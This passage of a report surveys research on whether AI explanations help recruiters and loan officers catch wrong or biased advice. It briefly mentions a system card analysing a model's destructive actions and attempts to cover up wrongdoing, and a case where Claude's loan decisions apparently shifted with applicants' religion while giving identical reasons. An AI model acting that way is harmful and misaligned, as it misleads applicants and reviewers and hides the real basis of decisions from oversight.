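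The researchers got the correct answers by making each edit and running the model again. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a piece of computer code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two variables. Anyone who can send prompts to a model can run this kind of test without seeing its activations.

### Closed models and useful answers

An operator can often only send prompts. If it uses a closed model, it submits an application and gets text back, while the activations stay on the developer's computers. A vendor that rents its model from a developer may have no more access than the operator does. Karvonen and Marks faced the same restriction. They measured bias in the outputs of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, but could apply their edit only to open-weight models.

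Developers can inspect their own models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes internal analyses of destructive actions and attempts to cover up wrongdoing. An employer can't assume that anyone has done similar work on how a model ranks CVs. Even if the developer has, the employer would have to rely on the developer's account of it, much as it relies on vendors for data about past decisions.

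An operator could instead run an open-weight model on its own computers. Anthropic has released trained autoencoders for several such models. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), they generate hundreds of words or word fragments for each activation, which takes too much computation to be practical for every word of a long text.

Even a complete and correct account of a model's computation might not help an applicant much. Suppose someone has held two relevant jobs, one for 36 months and one for 59, and the employer requires 96 months of experience. A correct account of Claude's addition would describe one path that estimates the sum at about 92 and another that works out that its last digit is 5. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes how another model, Llama 3.1 8B, adds by manipulating circular representations of numbers. The applicant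 needs to know that the selector counted 95 months and the minimum was 96, so that they can check their dates or ask why one month should matter.

An applicant would care much more about evidence that the selector had inferred their race. But someone would still have to run a paired-input test to find out whether that inference was why they didn't get the interview.

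## How well people follow an AI's written steps

Many reviewers can read a model's written reasoning, though most will never see its activations. Even if that reasoning were faithful to what drove a decision, it would help only readers who could tell which steps mattered and notice when one was wrong or missing. Researchers have tested how well people do this, mostly with maths problems and moral questions rather than job or loan applications.

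### Guessing which sentence mattered

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which earlier sentence a later one depends on. They collected written reasoning from two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, on 15 school maths problems that both models solved correctly. For each later sentence, the *target*, they used this procedure:

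1. Delete one earlier sentence and keep the others.
2. Have the model write the target again from there.
3. Have another language model rate how similar the old and new versions are in meaning, on a scale up to 10. A rating of 2 or lower counts as a change, and 8 or higher as no change.

The target *t* depends on the earlier sentence *c* if deleting *c* changes what the target means:

c → t if and only if M(q, all steps before t) ≉ M(q, all steps before t except c)

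Here q is the maths problem, M is the sentence the model writes next, and ≉ means "differs in meaning from". The models always chose the most likely next word, so only the deletion could change the result. The definition leaves out the sentence directly before the target because, if that sentence is deleted, the model writes it again.

Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree each answered 50 questions. Each question marked four sentences that came before a target sentence, which depended on exactly one of them. As a hint, participants saw how the target would begin if the sentence it depended on were missing.

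In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out his weekly total. After six sentences it writes the target, "Each sprint is 60 meters." The options are:

- **A:** an opening remark that James is doing sprints
- **B:** a restatement of the problem, including the length of each sprint
- **C:** "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- **D:** "First, let's understand the components here."

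The correct answer is C. Without C, the model begins its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find", so C presumably made the model more likely to go on listing facts before it calculated anything. B looks like the obvious answer because it contains the 60 metres, but the problem also gives that figure, so the model can still find it after B is gone.

Participants chose correctly 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best score was 48%. People with technical backgrounds or more experience of AI did no better, and neither did people who spent longer on a question. Accuracy was 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 20.9% on Qwen-3's. The second figure is below chance, so plausible wrong answers may have misled people.

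On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half the participants chose the same answer about what a sentence depended on, but these popular answers were wrong more often than right. Levy and colleagues give their accuracy as 42% in the abstract and 40% in the results. The 40% figure is presumably correct, since it equals 10 of the 25 questions, while 42% would be 10.5.

### Whether deletion is a fair test

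Deleting a sentence is a questionable way to measure dependence. If a fact appears twice, deleting either copy alone may change nothing, which can make it look as if neither copy mattered. This is why B was a wrong answer in the sprint question, even though the model may well have used it.

The test also measures the effect on one sentence, not on the final answer. Without C, the model would probably still have reached the correct total of 540 metres, perhaps by stating the facts in a different order. And deleting a sentence leaves a text that the model might never have written. If two options for the next sentence were almost equally likely, a trivial edit could switch the model from one to the other.

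One odd result came from a question about the price of 16 glasses. The target sentence, "Wait, is that right?", depended on "Okay, let's see", 17 sentences earlier. Without that opening, the model moved straight to a conclusion. Participants understandably chose a sentence that calculated the discounted price more often than any other.

The experiment shows that people are bad at predicting how an edit will change a model's next sentence. It doesn't show that they can't follow an argument or find a mistake in it, which a loan officer needs to do more often. But participants were usually wrong when they inferred that one statement led to another, so a reviewer who sees "debt is high" shortly before "reject" may be wrong to make the natural inference that the first led to the second.

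*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) uses a test closer to what a reviewer cares about. Like Jia and Mu's experiment, it corrupts a step and checks whether the final answer becomes wrong. On the ten questions it analysed this way, the models often recovered, which suggests many of the steps were redundant.

### How much a step changes the chance of the answer

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure a step's importance by how much it changes the chance of the final answer. They stop a model just before the step, have it finish 50 times, and count how often it reaches the answer it originally gave. Then they do the same from just after the step. The importance of the step is:

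A = Q − V

V is the share of runs started before the step that reach the original answer, and Q is the share of runs started after it that do. Suppose a selector rejects an applicant in 30 of 50 runs started before it writes that the applicant lacks audit experience, and in 45 of 50 started after. Writing that sentence raised the chance of rejection from 60% (V) to 90% (Q), so its importance is 0.3.

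Two steps that look alike can differ greatly in how much they change the chance that a model reaches its final answer. While working on a competition geometry problem, a model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again. This didn't change the chance. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, which led it to find a wrong sign, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%.

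For one small model, only 1.8% of written steps clearly changed the chance of the answer by more than 10 percentage points. Du and colleagues tested whether language models could find these steps by reading the text. Because the judges were not people and the problems were mathematical, the results are only indirect evidence about how people read a selector's reasons.

The best judge without special training beat chance but scored only about a ninth of the maximum possible given random variation in the measurements. Training helped, mainly when the reasoning led to a wrong answer. In those cases, 55–60% of the steps that the better trained judges ranked in their top 0.5% were important, compared with only 8–16% when the reasoning led to a right answer. Even judges trained for this task missed most of the important steps, so a reviewer who skims the same text probably would too.

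A step can have no importance on this measure and still be part of the reason for a decision. If a selector was always going to write that Ana's debt was high, V already takes that into account, so writing the sentence doesn't change V. Yet replacing it with a statement that her debt was low might change the outcome. The measure identifies steps that settled a decision that was still open.

Sometimes no step in an AI's written reasoning has much effect on its answer. Du and colleagues gave a small model 100 moral questions, with and without a hint that suggested an answer. Without the hint, 58% of its responses contained at least one important step. With the hint, only 15% did, because the answer was usually settled before the reasoning began. A hiring manager's note in an applicant's file could have the same effect.

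Responses to easy problems were also less likely to contain an important step. Levy and colleagues took their maths problems from one of the easier sets, so their participants were probably studying sentences that had little effect on the answer.

### Which errors readers notice

In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues tested whether people notice flaws in an explanation. They recruited 800 people online and showed each one picture, a short description of a situation, and an AI's reasoning and verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Some explanations were sound. In the others, the researchers had planted one of three errors: an *omission* (a missing step that the verdict needs), a *contradiction*, or a *hallucination* (a made-up detail). Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

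| Explanation | What it might look like in Ana's case | Participants who reported an error | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Gives her high debt and missed payments | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Omission | Leaves out the missed payments | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | Calls her debt low, then rejects her for high debt | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | Mentions a bankruptcy that isn't in her file | 66.3% | 2.22 |

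The 15.5% in the first row is the false-alarm rate. Some of the people who reported an omission would probably have reported an error anyway, so the 39.4% overstates how many noticed the omission. Omissions raised error reports by 24 percentage points over the false-alarm rate, while contradictions and hallucinations raised them by more than 50.

A contradiction or an invented bankruptcy is on the page, but to notice an omission, readers have to think of what should have been there. Some participants may also have considered the missing step too obvious to mention.

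Omissions matter most in selection because the missing factor may be the one that decided the case. If a selector's reasons ignore an applicant's five years of audit work, a recruiter who has read the CV has a fair chance of noticing. A hidden influence is harder to spot. Claude approved one of two loan applications that differed only in the applicant's religion and rejected the other, citing the same debt ratio both times, and neither argument had an obvious gap. Reviewers would probably notice an influence like this much less often than the 39.4% in Park's study, where participants had a missing step to find.

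### Agreement and confident wording

Park and colleagues gave each situation both a right and a wrong verdict, according to their dataset's labels. When the verdict was right, 31% of participants reported an error in explanations with omissions and 4% reported one in sound explanations. When it was wrong, the figures were 48% and 27%. Reports of an error rose by about as much for sound explanations as for flawed ones, so a wrong verdict seems to have made people more suspicious, which isn't unreasonable, but no better at telling the two apart. A recruiter who already wants to reject a candidate may therefore be especially likely to accept bad reasons for rejection.

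People who missed a planted error trusted the system almost as much as people who had read a sound explanation, with average ratings of 3.12 and 3.23. Those who reported the error rated their trust at 1.99 on average. When the error was an omission, participants missed it and reported high agreement or trust in 27.5% of cases, about twice the rate for the other two errors.

The researchers also varied the wording, using words such as "might" in some explanations and "definitely" in others. Participants reported errors in 50.4% of cases with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording. These figures appear to include explanations without errors, so part of the drop could be due to fewer false alarms. Agreement and trust barely changed. A vendor that made its selector sound more confident could therefore reduce scrutiny while users' reported trust stayed about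 the same.

Using another AI to check the explanations only partly solves the problem. Six models detected 70–94% of the contradictions but only 30–68% of the omissions. A prompt aimed at omissions caught 90% of them, but it also flagged half of the sound explanations. Omissions were also the most common error in explanations the models wrote themselves, without planted flaws.

### Long and branching reasoning

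Levy and colleagues kept their excerpts to about 20 sentences, but reasoning models often write much more. For *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026), annotators labelled 13 examples that averaged 156 sentences each. The researchers also surveyed nine experienced users, several of whom said such reasoning was too long and repetitive to keep in mind. Four of them had trouble connecting conclusions to their premises when a model branched off or went back to correct itself.

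In one example, a model wrote down some baseball statistics from memory and marked them as uncertain. In later steps, it repeated them as fact without new evidence. A guess about why an applicant had a gap in employment could be restated as fact in the same way, and a recruiter who read only the end would miss the original doubt.

Chen and colleagues built a tool that draws an AI's written reasoning as a diagram and marks possible errors. Sixteen users rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors, but nobody tried the same tasks with plain text. The tool's automatic checker found 80% of the errors in the labelled examples, but only 31% of its warnings were correct, so a reviewer would spend much of their time dismissing false ones.

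A summary of an AI's reasoning is easier to read than the original text. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, had 100 people rate one of four kinds of reasoning text. Readers rated their own understanding on a five-point scale, at 3.46 for DeepSeek-R1's original text and 4.55 for summaries of it. They also found the summaries much less mentally demanding. But the researchers didn't test whether people had actually understood either version, and a summary can omit the factor that changed the decision.

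Another option is to keep every step but change the layout. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 students explanations of school maths problems. Students who read ordinary text correctly judged whether an explanation was right 73.5% of the time, and those who used an interactive diagram did so 85.6% of the time. However, nine out of ten explanations contained an error, so someone who answered "incorrect" every time would have scored 90%, higher than either group.

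The students' success rate at finding the faulty step is more informative, at 66.1% with ordinary text and 85.2% with the diagram. The paper reports the same overall test statistic for three outcomes, which looks like a mistake, but its separate comparison of these two groups also favours the diagram. Each explanation had only four to seven steps, and a diagram of 150 steps could easily become as confusing as the text.

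Shorter text isn't necessarily easier to check. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 24 professionals judged an AI's answers to questions from a critical-thinking test of the kind some employers give applicants. When the answer was wrong, the estimated chance that they would say so was 25% for short responses, 54% for medium ones and 31% for long ones.

This is weak evidence for a best length. The 95% confidence intervals for medium responses (36–71%) and long responses (17–49%) overlap. The longest response had only 150 words. Only seven of the 15 responses were wrong, so each length had two or three wrong responses on average, and one or two easy questions could have produced the pattern.

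The low scores are more worrying than the differences between them. The researchers planted errors only in the final yes-or-no conclusion, so each wrong answer contradicted the sound reasoning above it. Participants accepted most of the wrong answers anyway when the response was short or long. Their comments suggest they tended to defer to the conclusion instead of checking it against the reasoning.

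### Recruiters and loan officers

None of these experiments tested recruiters or loan officers on real applications. They would probably also have trouble noticing omissions, since both people and language models did in the experiments, and the difficulty doesn't depend on anything specific to moral questions. They would probably find long, branching reasoning tiring to read too, especially if they had many files to review.

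Professional experience may not help people much in rejecting an AI's wrong suggestions when they come with written reasoning. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared professional tutors with people recruited online on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave a wrong suggestion with written reasoning, the tutors' decisions were wrong 75.0% of the time and the other group's 79.7%, not a significant difference. The tutors resisted wrong suggestions significantly better when the AI gave no reasoning, so the written reasoning may have reduced the benefit of their expertise.

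The exact detection rates are much less likely to carry over. A recruiter with a list of required qualifications might notice a missing one more easily than Park's participants noticed a missing step in a moral argument. But those participants each judged a single explanation and had been asked to look for errors, while a recruiter may be reading the fiftieth of the day without being asked to do so. The 29% from Levy and colleagues is an even poorer guide, because it comes from simple maths problems and a test of dependence that few reviewers would need to pass.

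Researchers could test whether recruiters notice omissions by planting some in a selector's explanations of real applications, mixed with enough sound explanations to measure false alarms. They could also use tasks from *ReTrace* (2025), which asks readers to summarise a model's strategy, find the step at which it settled on an answer and point out redundant steps. Researchers need to test the effect of confident wording in this setting too, since a loan officer who is accountable for bad loans may be harder to reassure than someone paid to judge one moral question.

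## Whether explanations improve reviewers' decisions

People often fail to notice what is missing from an AI's reasoning, but an explanation might still improve a reviewer's decisions. Several research groups have tested this by asking people to judge applications with an AI's advice and explaining the advice to only some of them.

### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

A useful explanation makes reviewers more likely to accept the selector's advice when it is right and less likely when it is wrong. Researchers call accepting wrong advice *overreliance*. The overall rate at which reviewers agree with the selector doesn't measure overreliance.

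Suppose a selector gives advice on 100 applications and is right about 75 of them. The numbers below are invented.

| | Right advice accepted (of 75) | Wrong advice accepted (of 25) | All advice accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 15 | 75 | 70 |
| Revealing explanation | 70 | 5 | 75 | 90 |
| Persuasive explanation | 72 | 22 | 94 | 75 |

The revealing explanation leaves overall agreement at 75, but reviewers make 20 more correct decisions. The persuasive explanation raises agreement to 94 and improves accuracy a little, because the selector is usually right. But reviewers catch only 3 of the selector's 25 mistakes, down from 10, and are no more accurate than the selector alone.

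Researchers can fill in a table like this only if they know which decisions were right. Employers rarely find out how a rejected candidate would have done in the job, so most experiments use made-up applications and a fixed standard for which decisions are right.

### Heatmaps and charts in CV screening

*Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) reports five online experiments with 1,403 people. Participants played a recruiter looking for a head of quality management at a car company. Each judged 16 two-page CVs against a list of criteria that half of the candidates met. Some got no advice, while the others saw the result of a supposed prescreening that was right about 75% of the time.

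The first two experiments gave no explanations and tested whether it mattered if the advice came from a colleague or an AI, which made little difference. Students judged 72.7% of CVs correctly when the advice was right and 57.6% when it was wrong. For people who worked in human resources (HR), the figures were 71.4% and 55.9%, so experience didn't seem to protect them from wrong advice, though they averaged only about three years of it.

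The other three experiments tested explanations on students. A heatmap shaded words in the CV darker the more they supposedly mattered to the AI. A simpler version used bar charts to show how fully the candidate met each criterion.

| Explanation | Correct with no advice | Correct with advice only | Correct with advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap, 60 seconds per CV | 70.6% | 73.7% | 74.4% |
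| Heatmap, no time limit | 72.7% | 72.8% | 73.6% |
| Bar charts | 72.0% | 72.6% | 74.3% |

The groups with explanations did slightly better each time than the groups with advice alone, but the difference was never significant. A benefit of a point or two is possible. The explanations also didn't significantly reduce overreliance, even when participants had unlimited time.

Across these three experiments, people accepted 37–39% of the wrong advice. That overstates the advice's influence, because people with no advice misjudged 27–29% of the CVs. Compared with having no advice, wrong advice added about 10 errors per 100 CVs, and right advice prevented between 4 and 8. If a quarter of the advice is wrong, the effects in the bar chart experiment nearly cancel out, leaving a net reduction of about 1.3 errors per 100 CVs (0.75 × 4.8 − 0.25 × 9.1). An employer could therefore gain more from a more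 accurate selector than from a better explanation of this one.

People who saw the bar charts alongside wrong advice were more confident in their decisions than people who got no advice. Cecil and colleagues suggest that the charts made bad advice easier to detect, but participants weren't significantly better at rejecting it. Greater confidence could do harm if accuracy doesn't improve, because a confident recruiter has less reason to ask for a second opinion.

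*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) reports a small pilot study of lending decisions. Participants accepted 62.0% of wrong recommendations with no explanation, 62.5% with an explanation based on the applicant's features, and 70.9% when the explanation consisted of predicted outcomes. Because this was a pilot and participants didn't need lending experience, the last figure is only tentative evidence that some kinds of explanation increase overreliance.

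### HR managers' ratings and understanding

An explanation can also fail earlier, if reviewers misunderstand what is on the screen. Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, tested this with 410 HR managers in Germany, using a recreation of part of a commercial dashboard that ranks applicants. In the original dashboard, the top candidate had an A grade despite a much lower "skill match" than candidates further down, and nothing on the screen explained why.

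Every manager first assessed the plain dashboard, then a version with one of three additions: the features that mattered most, a "what if?" counterfactual, or the model's general ranking criteria. They rated each version on qualities such as trustworthiness and usefulness. They also answered "yes", "no" or "you can't tell" to five factual statements about it, such as that the person in second place had more suitable skills.

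All three additions significantly raised the average ratings, for example from 3.10 to 3.31 for important features. Understanding mostly stayed the same or got worse. The table shows the average number of correct answers out of five before and after the addition, grouped by how the managers rated their own knowledge of AI. Asterisks mark significant changes.

| Addition | Low AI knowledge | Medium | High |
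|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.75 → 2.95 | 1.98 → 3.35* |
| "What if?" | 2.93 → 2.36* | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.29 → 2.55 |
| Ranking criteria | 2.73 → 2.17* | 2.68 → 2.20* | 2.48 → 2.04* |

The one improvement was large, at 1.37 points, but the group that made it started unusually low. It scored 1.98 on the plain dashboard, the lowest starting score of all nine groups, while the other two groups with high AI knowledge scored 2.29 and 2.48 on the same dashboard. Picking answers at random would give an average of 1.67. If the group had started at about 2.4, like its peers, it would have gained about 1 point. That would still be a real improvement, and the group's final score was the highest in the study, so listing the important features may well help people who know a lot about AI, though probably by less than the 1.37 points measured.

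The declines are also hard to interpret because no group saw the plain dashboard twice. Some managers may have done worse the second time because they were tired or bored. Even so, the ratings are a poor guide for a vendor. Managers rated the ranking criteria about as highly as the other additions, even though they were the only addition after which all three groups understood less.

### Written reasons for rejection

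Language models can give reviewers written reasons, which can be more persuasive than a chart. In a field experiment first described in *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 228 evaluators screened 48 entries to a social innovation competition run by MIT Solve. Some worked alone, some saw a language model's recommendation, and some saw the same recommendation with written reasons. This is closer to admissions than most experiments, since the evaluators were experienced and the entries were long documents by real applicants.

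Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that the AI's recommendation alone improved evaluators' decisions, as measured against those of an independent expert panel. Adding reasons made evaluators follow the AI more often but didn't improve their decisions. They became especially likely to follow advice to reject, including for entries the panel thought should go through. The researchers attribute this to persuasive text replacing the evaluators' own checking.

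An earlier analysis of the same experiment found that both groups with AI help did better than people working alone, so it isn't settled whether giving reasons cancels out the benefit of the advice. Both analyses found that reasons made people more likely to follow the advice.

In selection, wrong rejections are more worrying than wrong acceptances because they tend to stay hidden. An interviewer will probably notice if a recruiter shortlists an unsuitable candidate, but when a recruiter rejects a good one for a plausible reason, nobody looks at the application again.

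An eye-tracking experiment with nurse schedulers supports the idea that reviewers can end up reading an explanation instead of checking the case themselves. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports that schedulers who got explanations looked more at them and less at the shift plan they had to decide on. They spoke well of the explanations, but didn't accept significantly more or less of the advice. In hiring, a recruiter might similarly read the selector's account of a CV instead of the CV.

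### Following biased advice

In the experiments so far, the AI's mistakes followed no pattern. A biased selector makes mistakes that all favour the same group, which reviewers might notice more easily. Kuhl and Bush (2025) tested this in *When Bias Backfires* by having 294 people each choose between two job candidates 60 times. Each candidate had a photo and scores for experience, references, soft skills and education. Participants made the first 20 choices alone, the next 20 with an AI's recommendations and the last 20 alone again.

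In 14 of the 20 pairs with advice, one candidate was a man and the other a woman. The "AI" was a simple rule that, in these mixed pairs, always recommended the man to half the participants and the woman to the other half. Some participants also saw a counterfactual, for example that the AI would have recommended candidate B if B's education score had been higher. These counterfactuals were unfaithful because only gender determined the recommendation in mixed pairs, so raising the score would not have changed it.

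When the two candidates had similar qualifications, participants followed the advice about 70% of the time, and the explanations didn't significantly change this. When asked in an optional question at the end whether they had noticed anything about the tool, only 8 of the 294 participants mentioned a systematic bias. Others may have noticed one without writing it down, but 51 people offered theories about how the AI chose, such as that it favoured education or the candidate on the left.

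The recommended candidate always beat the other on at least one score, so each recommendation looked defensible on its own. Claude's paired loan decisions were defensible in the same way, but these participants had a much stronger pattern to notice, because 14 of their 20 recommendations were biased.

In the last 20 choices, people who had seen biased advice without explanations shifted towards the gender the AI had favoured, while those who had also seen counterfactual explanations shifted the other way (p = 0.003 for the difference in pattern). Kuhl and Bush think the explanations may have made people react against the AI's bias.

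That is possible, but the evidence is limited. The analysis used only pairs in which the man and woman had equal total scores, and only 130 participants saw such a pair both before and after the advice. Most of them probably saw just one or two each time. Even if the reversal is real, replacing a preference for men with a preference for women doesn't make the decisions fairer.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment on race, in which 528 people screened CVs with simulated AI models and tended to copy the AI's racial preferences. Bias fell by 13% among people who first took an implicit association test, which is meant to detect subconscious bias (University of Washington, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds*, 2025). An employer could add such a test to its training fairly cheaply, but a 13% reduction would leave most of the bias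 in place.

### Choosing not to see an explanation

Most experiments show every participant an explanation, whereas real reviewers can often leave it unopened. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, studied whether people choose to look at explanations, using real $10,000 loans from a private US lender.

*Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes how Chan recruited 2,512 people online to act as loan officers. They reviewed pairs of unemployed borrowers. In each pair, the AI put one borrower's risk of default at less than 10% and the other's at more than 90%. Participants could follow the AI and fund only the low-risk borrower, or override it and approve both loans. Some participants earned a fixed bonus of $0.50, while others earned $1 only if the loan was repaid.

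People overrode the AI more often when the explanation showed that it had counted a borrower's race or gender as a sign of higher risk. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the study, reports that equal treatment rose by 7.4 percentage points, or 40.6%. This implies an increase from about 18% to 26%, so most people apparently still followed advice they knew penalised a group.

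Whether the people who overrode the AI made a better decision depends on values as well as facts, because they gave up some expected repayment to avoid treating borrowers differently by race or gender. The explanation let them make that choice knowingly. This was also the easiest kind of bias to recognise, since the explanation named race and gender. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) points out that many models don't use such attributes directly but rely on stand-ins, such as a zip code for race or the university attended for gender. A loan officer who reads that the zip code lowered a score may see no reason to object.

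*Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that about 80% of people chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when they had the option. A bonus for repayment made people more likely to look at the scores but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation.

Chan interprets that gap as willful ignorance, meaning that people who stood to gain from the AI's advice preferred not to learn that it was discriminatory. Laziness doesn't explain the gap, because it almost vanished when the explanation contained no demographic information. Other participants, who could impose penalties, took 13.3% of earnings from people who were paid for repayment and accepted biased advice. Penalties were 51% higher for those who had chosen not to find out whether the advice was biased.

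The participants weren't professional loan officers, and the bonuses were tiny. A professional might be more careful because of the law and their reputation, or more reluctant to look at the explanation because their salary is at stake. Either way, providing an "explain" button doesn't mean anyone will press it. A lender could check how often its staff use it, or put the explanation on the same screen as the score.

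Chan's second experiment found another reason people pass up useful explanations. The AI had labelled a loan as high risk, possibly because the applicant had a two-year gap in employment. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the cause. Then they learned, for free, that the applicant had spent those two years studying full-time for a professional certificate.

That should have made the explanation more valuable. A loan officer who knows about the certificate can discount the label if the gap caused it, but should give the label more weight if something else did. Yet the amount people were willing to pay for the explanation fell by 25.6%, and it rose by 23.7% only after someone explained the logic to them. So reviewers may skip an explanation just when they have information about the applicant that the selector lacks, which is when a human reviewer has the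 most to contribute.

### Making advice cheaper to check

These results are discouraging, but most of the explanations did little to help people check the advice. Explanations may improve decisions when they make mistakes in the advice quicker to find.

A busy reviewer will check a recommendation if the expected benefit is greater than the cost:

p · L > c

Here p is the chance, in the reviewer's view, that the advice is wrong, L is how bad a wrong decision would be, and c is the effort of checking. Suppose a recruiter thinks that 5% of rejections are wrong and that a wrong rejection is as bad as losing an hour of work. Checking is then worth up to three minutes. If reading the whole CV takes five, the recruiter will accept the advice without reading it. If the explanation is that the candidate lacks a required licence, with a link to the part of the CV that lists licences, checking might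 take one minute, and the recruiter will do it.

The same explanation can also lower p. If it sounds so authoritative that the recruiter thinks only 1% of rejections are wrong, checking is worth just 36 seconds, and the recruiter will skip it again. This may have happened with the written reasons in the MIT Solve experiment.

Many explanations barely make a decision easier to check. If a loan officer learns that debt contributed −80 points to Ana's score, the officer can't confirm that number from anything in her file. An explanation that the lender counted a missed payment in a particular month is more useful, because the officer can quickly check her credit record to see whether it happened.

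In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) compared explanations with evidence in a study of fact-checking. They showed 208 people an AI's verdicts on whether claims were true, with its certainty as a percentage. Some people also got a written explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. Everyone could open the two documents on which the AI had based its verdict. For each verdict, participants either used it or asked for more research.

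Participants overwhelmingly said the documents were the most useful source of information, whether or not the AI was right and whether or not they had an explanation. People who trusted the AI less tended to rely more on the documents, while those who trusted it more tended to rely on the explanations. Participants with written explanations used the documents less, but returned to them when an explanation seemed insufficient or flawed.

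This supports giving reviewers easy access to the relevant part of an application. But reviewers can find evidence useful and still decide wrongly, and a fluent explanation can draw them away from the evidence even when it is one click away. They may also not click through to it. Warren and colleagues cite earlier work in which people opened the sources behind an AI's answers only 22–28% of the time. A selector could avoid both problems by quoting the relevant lines of the application next to its recommendation, so that the reviewer reads the evidence first.

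Cecil's bar charts are hard to reconcile with the argument about checking. They presented a separate claim about each criterion, which a recruiter could compare with the CV, but they didn't significantly improve decisions. One possible reason is that the charts didn't show where in the CV to look, so people still had to search two pages for each criterion, as they would have without a chart. Nobody seems to have compared charts with quoted evidence in hiring, which would be more useful than another comparison of chart styles.

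Easier checking helps a reviewer catch a false statement about something the selector overlooked, such as a licence. Even with better design, it can't expose a factor that the explanation leaves out. In Claude's paired loan decisions, a link to the debt ratio would have confirmed the figure without revealing any influence of religion.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another remedy is to hide the AI's advice until the reviewer has made a first decision. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues used this procedure in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), in which 283 people predicted whether university students in Portugal would graduate or drop out. Participants saw a student's grades and background, made a prediction, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. Three of the four groups also got an explanation, in the form of highlighting, a bar chart or text.

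Participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% on their first choices to 72.3% on their final ones. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases, or 73%, so participants with its help did no better than the AI alone. When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong, so they could tell good advice from bad only to some extent.

Participants also paid little attention to many of the explanations. The researchers hid an instruction in one of them to choose the wrong answer as proof of reading, and 87% of those who saw that explanation missed the instruction. The test was a little unfair, because the AI had agreed with everyone's first choice on that case, so they had no particular reason to read on. Participants spent only about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them. If a selector and a recruiter share a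 prejudice, having the recruiter decide first won't expose it, because the recruiter will see agreement and move on.

When participants did read the explanation, it didn't always help them judge whether the AI was right. Among people with no experience of AI, those given text explanations switched to the AI's answer 76.7% of the time when it was right and 73.3% of the time when it was wrong.

Everyone in this analysis decided first, so it can't show whether deciding first reduced overreliance. Spillner and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which procedures that force people to think before they accept advice, such as deciding first, reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but participants liked the procedures less. In the apartment-pricing experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, estimating the price first also removed the harm from seeing the model's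 formula.

Besides being unpopular, the procedure may make people cling to their mistakes. The longer Spillner's participants spent on their first choice, the less likely they were to change it. The procedure also uses up most of the time the selector was supposed to save. No employer with 2,400 applications for a job will have someone judge each one before looking at the score. It could work for cases near the pass mark, or for a university like Virginia Tech, where a person scores every essay anyway.

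### Changing what the selector tells the reviewer

A selector could also flag the cases that need careful thought and leave the answer to the reviewer. Knowledge at Wharton's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* describes an experiment in which an AI either told players of a game what move to make or prompted them to think harder. Telling them the move helped more with the immediate decision, but players who got only the prompt also played better in the moves that followed. A lender might accept slightly worse decisions on the flagged files if its staff became better at judging the rest. That benefit may not carry over, though, because job and loan applications don't follow from one another as moves in a game do.

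The operator can also choose which recommendations to make, based on where reviewers need help. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) compared several recommendation algorithms in a hiring experiment, and the one that took into account how people respond to advice led to the best decisions. This result didn't depend on everyone understanding their algorithm, since 376 of the 961 people who received recommendations got a comprehension question about theirs wrong.

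Finally, an operator can give the reviewer information that the selector doesn't have. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* describes a Chinese small-business lender that stopped relying on AI alone in the second half of 2023. Its loan officers now see the AI's recommendation and draw on a short interview with the borrower and the employee who brought in the application. A loan officer who hears in that interview why someone stopped working for two years has a reason to disagree with a high-risk label. Chan's second experiment suggests that the officer may also need some training to recognise when to ask what caused the label.

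## What rejected applicants are told

A rejected applicant usually has only a letter, while a reviewer who doubts the selector's advice can check it against the application. What the letter contains depends on where the applicant lives and what they applied for. In the European Union, people can demand an explanation of an automated decision. In the United States, lenders must give reasons when they reject someone, but employers mostly don't have to.

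### Whether Europeans have a right to an explanation

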